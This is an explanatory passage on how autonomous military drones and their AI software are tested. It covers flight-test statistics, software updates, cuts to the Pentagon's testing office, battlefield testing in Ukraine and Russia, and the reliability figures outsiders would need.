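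Even if nothing had gone wrong on any of the 21 flights, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 13 per cent. But this calculation doesn't really apply, because the team did not test the same software each time, and a flight without failures is evidence only about the version used on it.

The team could work this way because safety pilots sat in the aircraft and could disconnect the AI. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the jet's safety system lets engineers update the software from flight data and fly it again within hours. The system is a form of runtime assurance, and it makes the X-62A an excellent place to develop software. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that new sensors will widen the range of software the jet can test. Although the X-62A's record shows that people can safely test software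 as it changes, it does not show that the same software would be safe in a cheap factory-built drone, which will have no safety pilot.

A small update can also do unexpected harm. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in which fixing one fault creates others. When developers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars swerved so aggressively that they crashed more. THAAD, an American missile-defence system, failed tests after software upgrades as late as 2020.

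War on the Rocks (2025) expects armies to update their weapons "at the speed of software". If updates came weekly and each needed 3,000 new test flights, that would mean about 430 flights a day. Engineers can avoid some of this testing by keeping critical code separate, so that a new map display does not require new tests of the flight controls. They can also run the old and new versions on the same recorded flights and study every difference. Neither method helps much when they retrain a large neural network, because any part of its behaviour can change. The manual notes that even training twice on the same data can produce different models.

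Refusing updates is also unsafe. If a drone's software stays the same for a year, the enemy has a year to study it, and the drone becomes easier to deceive.

### Testing capacity in the United States

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, in 1983, after failures in testing weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office approves test plans and reports to Congress on whether weapons work. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that testers already lacked the right facilities, tools and expertise for AI.

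Four months later Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the cuts would also return the office to its legal role and place more trust in the armed services. A former senior official told DefenseScoop that the memo did not explain who had done the review or why 30 was the right number. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources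 who gave another reason for the cuts, the office's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes that one of the gaps in expertise was in electronic warfare, the field most important for testing drones under jamming. The testing office also lost access to much of its test data for about two months.

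The office has regained some of its lost posts. GAO counted 30 authorised civilian positions in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. But the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because of cancellations and mergers. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, although Congress had given it $10.6 million to expand that work. A new drone on that route could reach troops without the office reviewing it.

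GAO warned of a risk, and much of its warning rests on interviews with overworked staff. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not yet show a clear decline. DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, about the same share as in earlier years, though the fiscal year ended only four months after the cuts. It found 4 of 11 systems effective (36 per cent), compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years, but with so few systems the difference could easily be chance.

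In his August 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing instead of eliminating it. He accepts that testing can be slow. The MQ-8C, a later version of the Fire Scout helicopter drone, first flew about a year after the Navy ordered it but took another six years, until 2019, to be ready for operations. By contrast, the Pentagon fielded Switchblade attack drones quickly, but they underperformed in Ukraine because limited testing had not prepared them for the heavy jamming there. Steckler wants the Pentagon to invest in better test environments and in *red teams*, people who play the enemy and try to make a system fail.

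Officials are right that old procedures suit cheap, fast-changing drones poorly, but testing harder systems faster takes more specialists, at least at first, and the Pentagon cut specialists before it had the new methods. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for involving testers earlier and testing in shorter cycles. GAO reported that the Pentagon fully agreed with seven, but the Pentagon had carried out none by August 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

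### Combat as the test

Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Its forces can accept more failures because the drones are cheap and there are many alternatives. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

Russia also selects drone designs by how they perform in combat. Bondar found that the state pays for mass production only after a design has worked there, as it did with the Molniya. Private drone schools speed this up by letting operators try new equipment in training and report problems to its engineers. Russia has kept revising the V2U while using it in combat, despite civilian casualties.

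Combat has advantages as a test. The jamming, weather and camouflage are real, the enemy adapts, and there are many trials. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so if they were all the same model, its forces could collect 3,000 trials in eight hours.

Learning from combat requires somebody to record what happened. From the ground, a drone that crashed because of a software fault may look the same as one that lost its way under jamming. Units also have more reason to film hits than misses. And they choose when to launch, so a drone may earn an impressive record on clear days against easy targets. Combat can therefore show fairly quickly that a drone is useful without showing how often it fails, or why.

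Combat is a much worse test of whether a drone attacks the wrong people than of whether it hits its targets. A unit notices when its drones miss, and can switch to another model. It may never learn that a drone without a link to its operator hit a farmer's van, and the people in the van had no say in the drone's use. If a drone's ability to choose targets is first tested in combat, civilians suffer much of the harm from its faults, as the strike in Zaporizhzhia suggests.

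Steckler thinks that Ukraine's approach works for cheap drones that people still largely control, but that more autonomous ones need more proof. This seems right, because the soldier's rule depends on someone noticing that a drone has gone wrong.

### What outsiders would need to see

The public can now see less of the American evidence. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's annual reports from its public website. An official said enemies could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is a reasonable worry about new reports, but rivals have had years to copy the old ones. POGO, a watchdog group that has preserved removed documents, points out that the law requires an unclassified annual report to be published online.

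An army could publish a useful reliability claim without revealing which paint pattern or jamming signal defeats its drone. Outsiders would need to know:

- the number of launches, including drones that crashed early or disappeared
- what counted as a failure, with the definition fixed before the trials
- the number of attacks on people or objects the drone should have spared, separately from missed targets
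- the broad conditions, such as night, snow, towns and jamming, with the number of trials in each
- whether a red team could choose its own methods, and how long it had
- who ran the trials, and whether the developers had seen the test data
- which software version flew, and what has changed since

An independent office with access to the secret details could confirm that the published figures were honest. Without such figures, even a high strike rate is hard to use. Shield AI's claimed rate of 75 per cent, for example, does not show how many munitions flew, how heavy the jamming was, or what the other 25 per cent hit.
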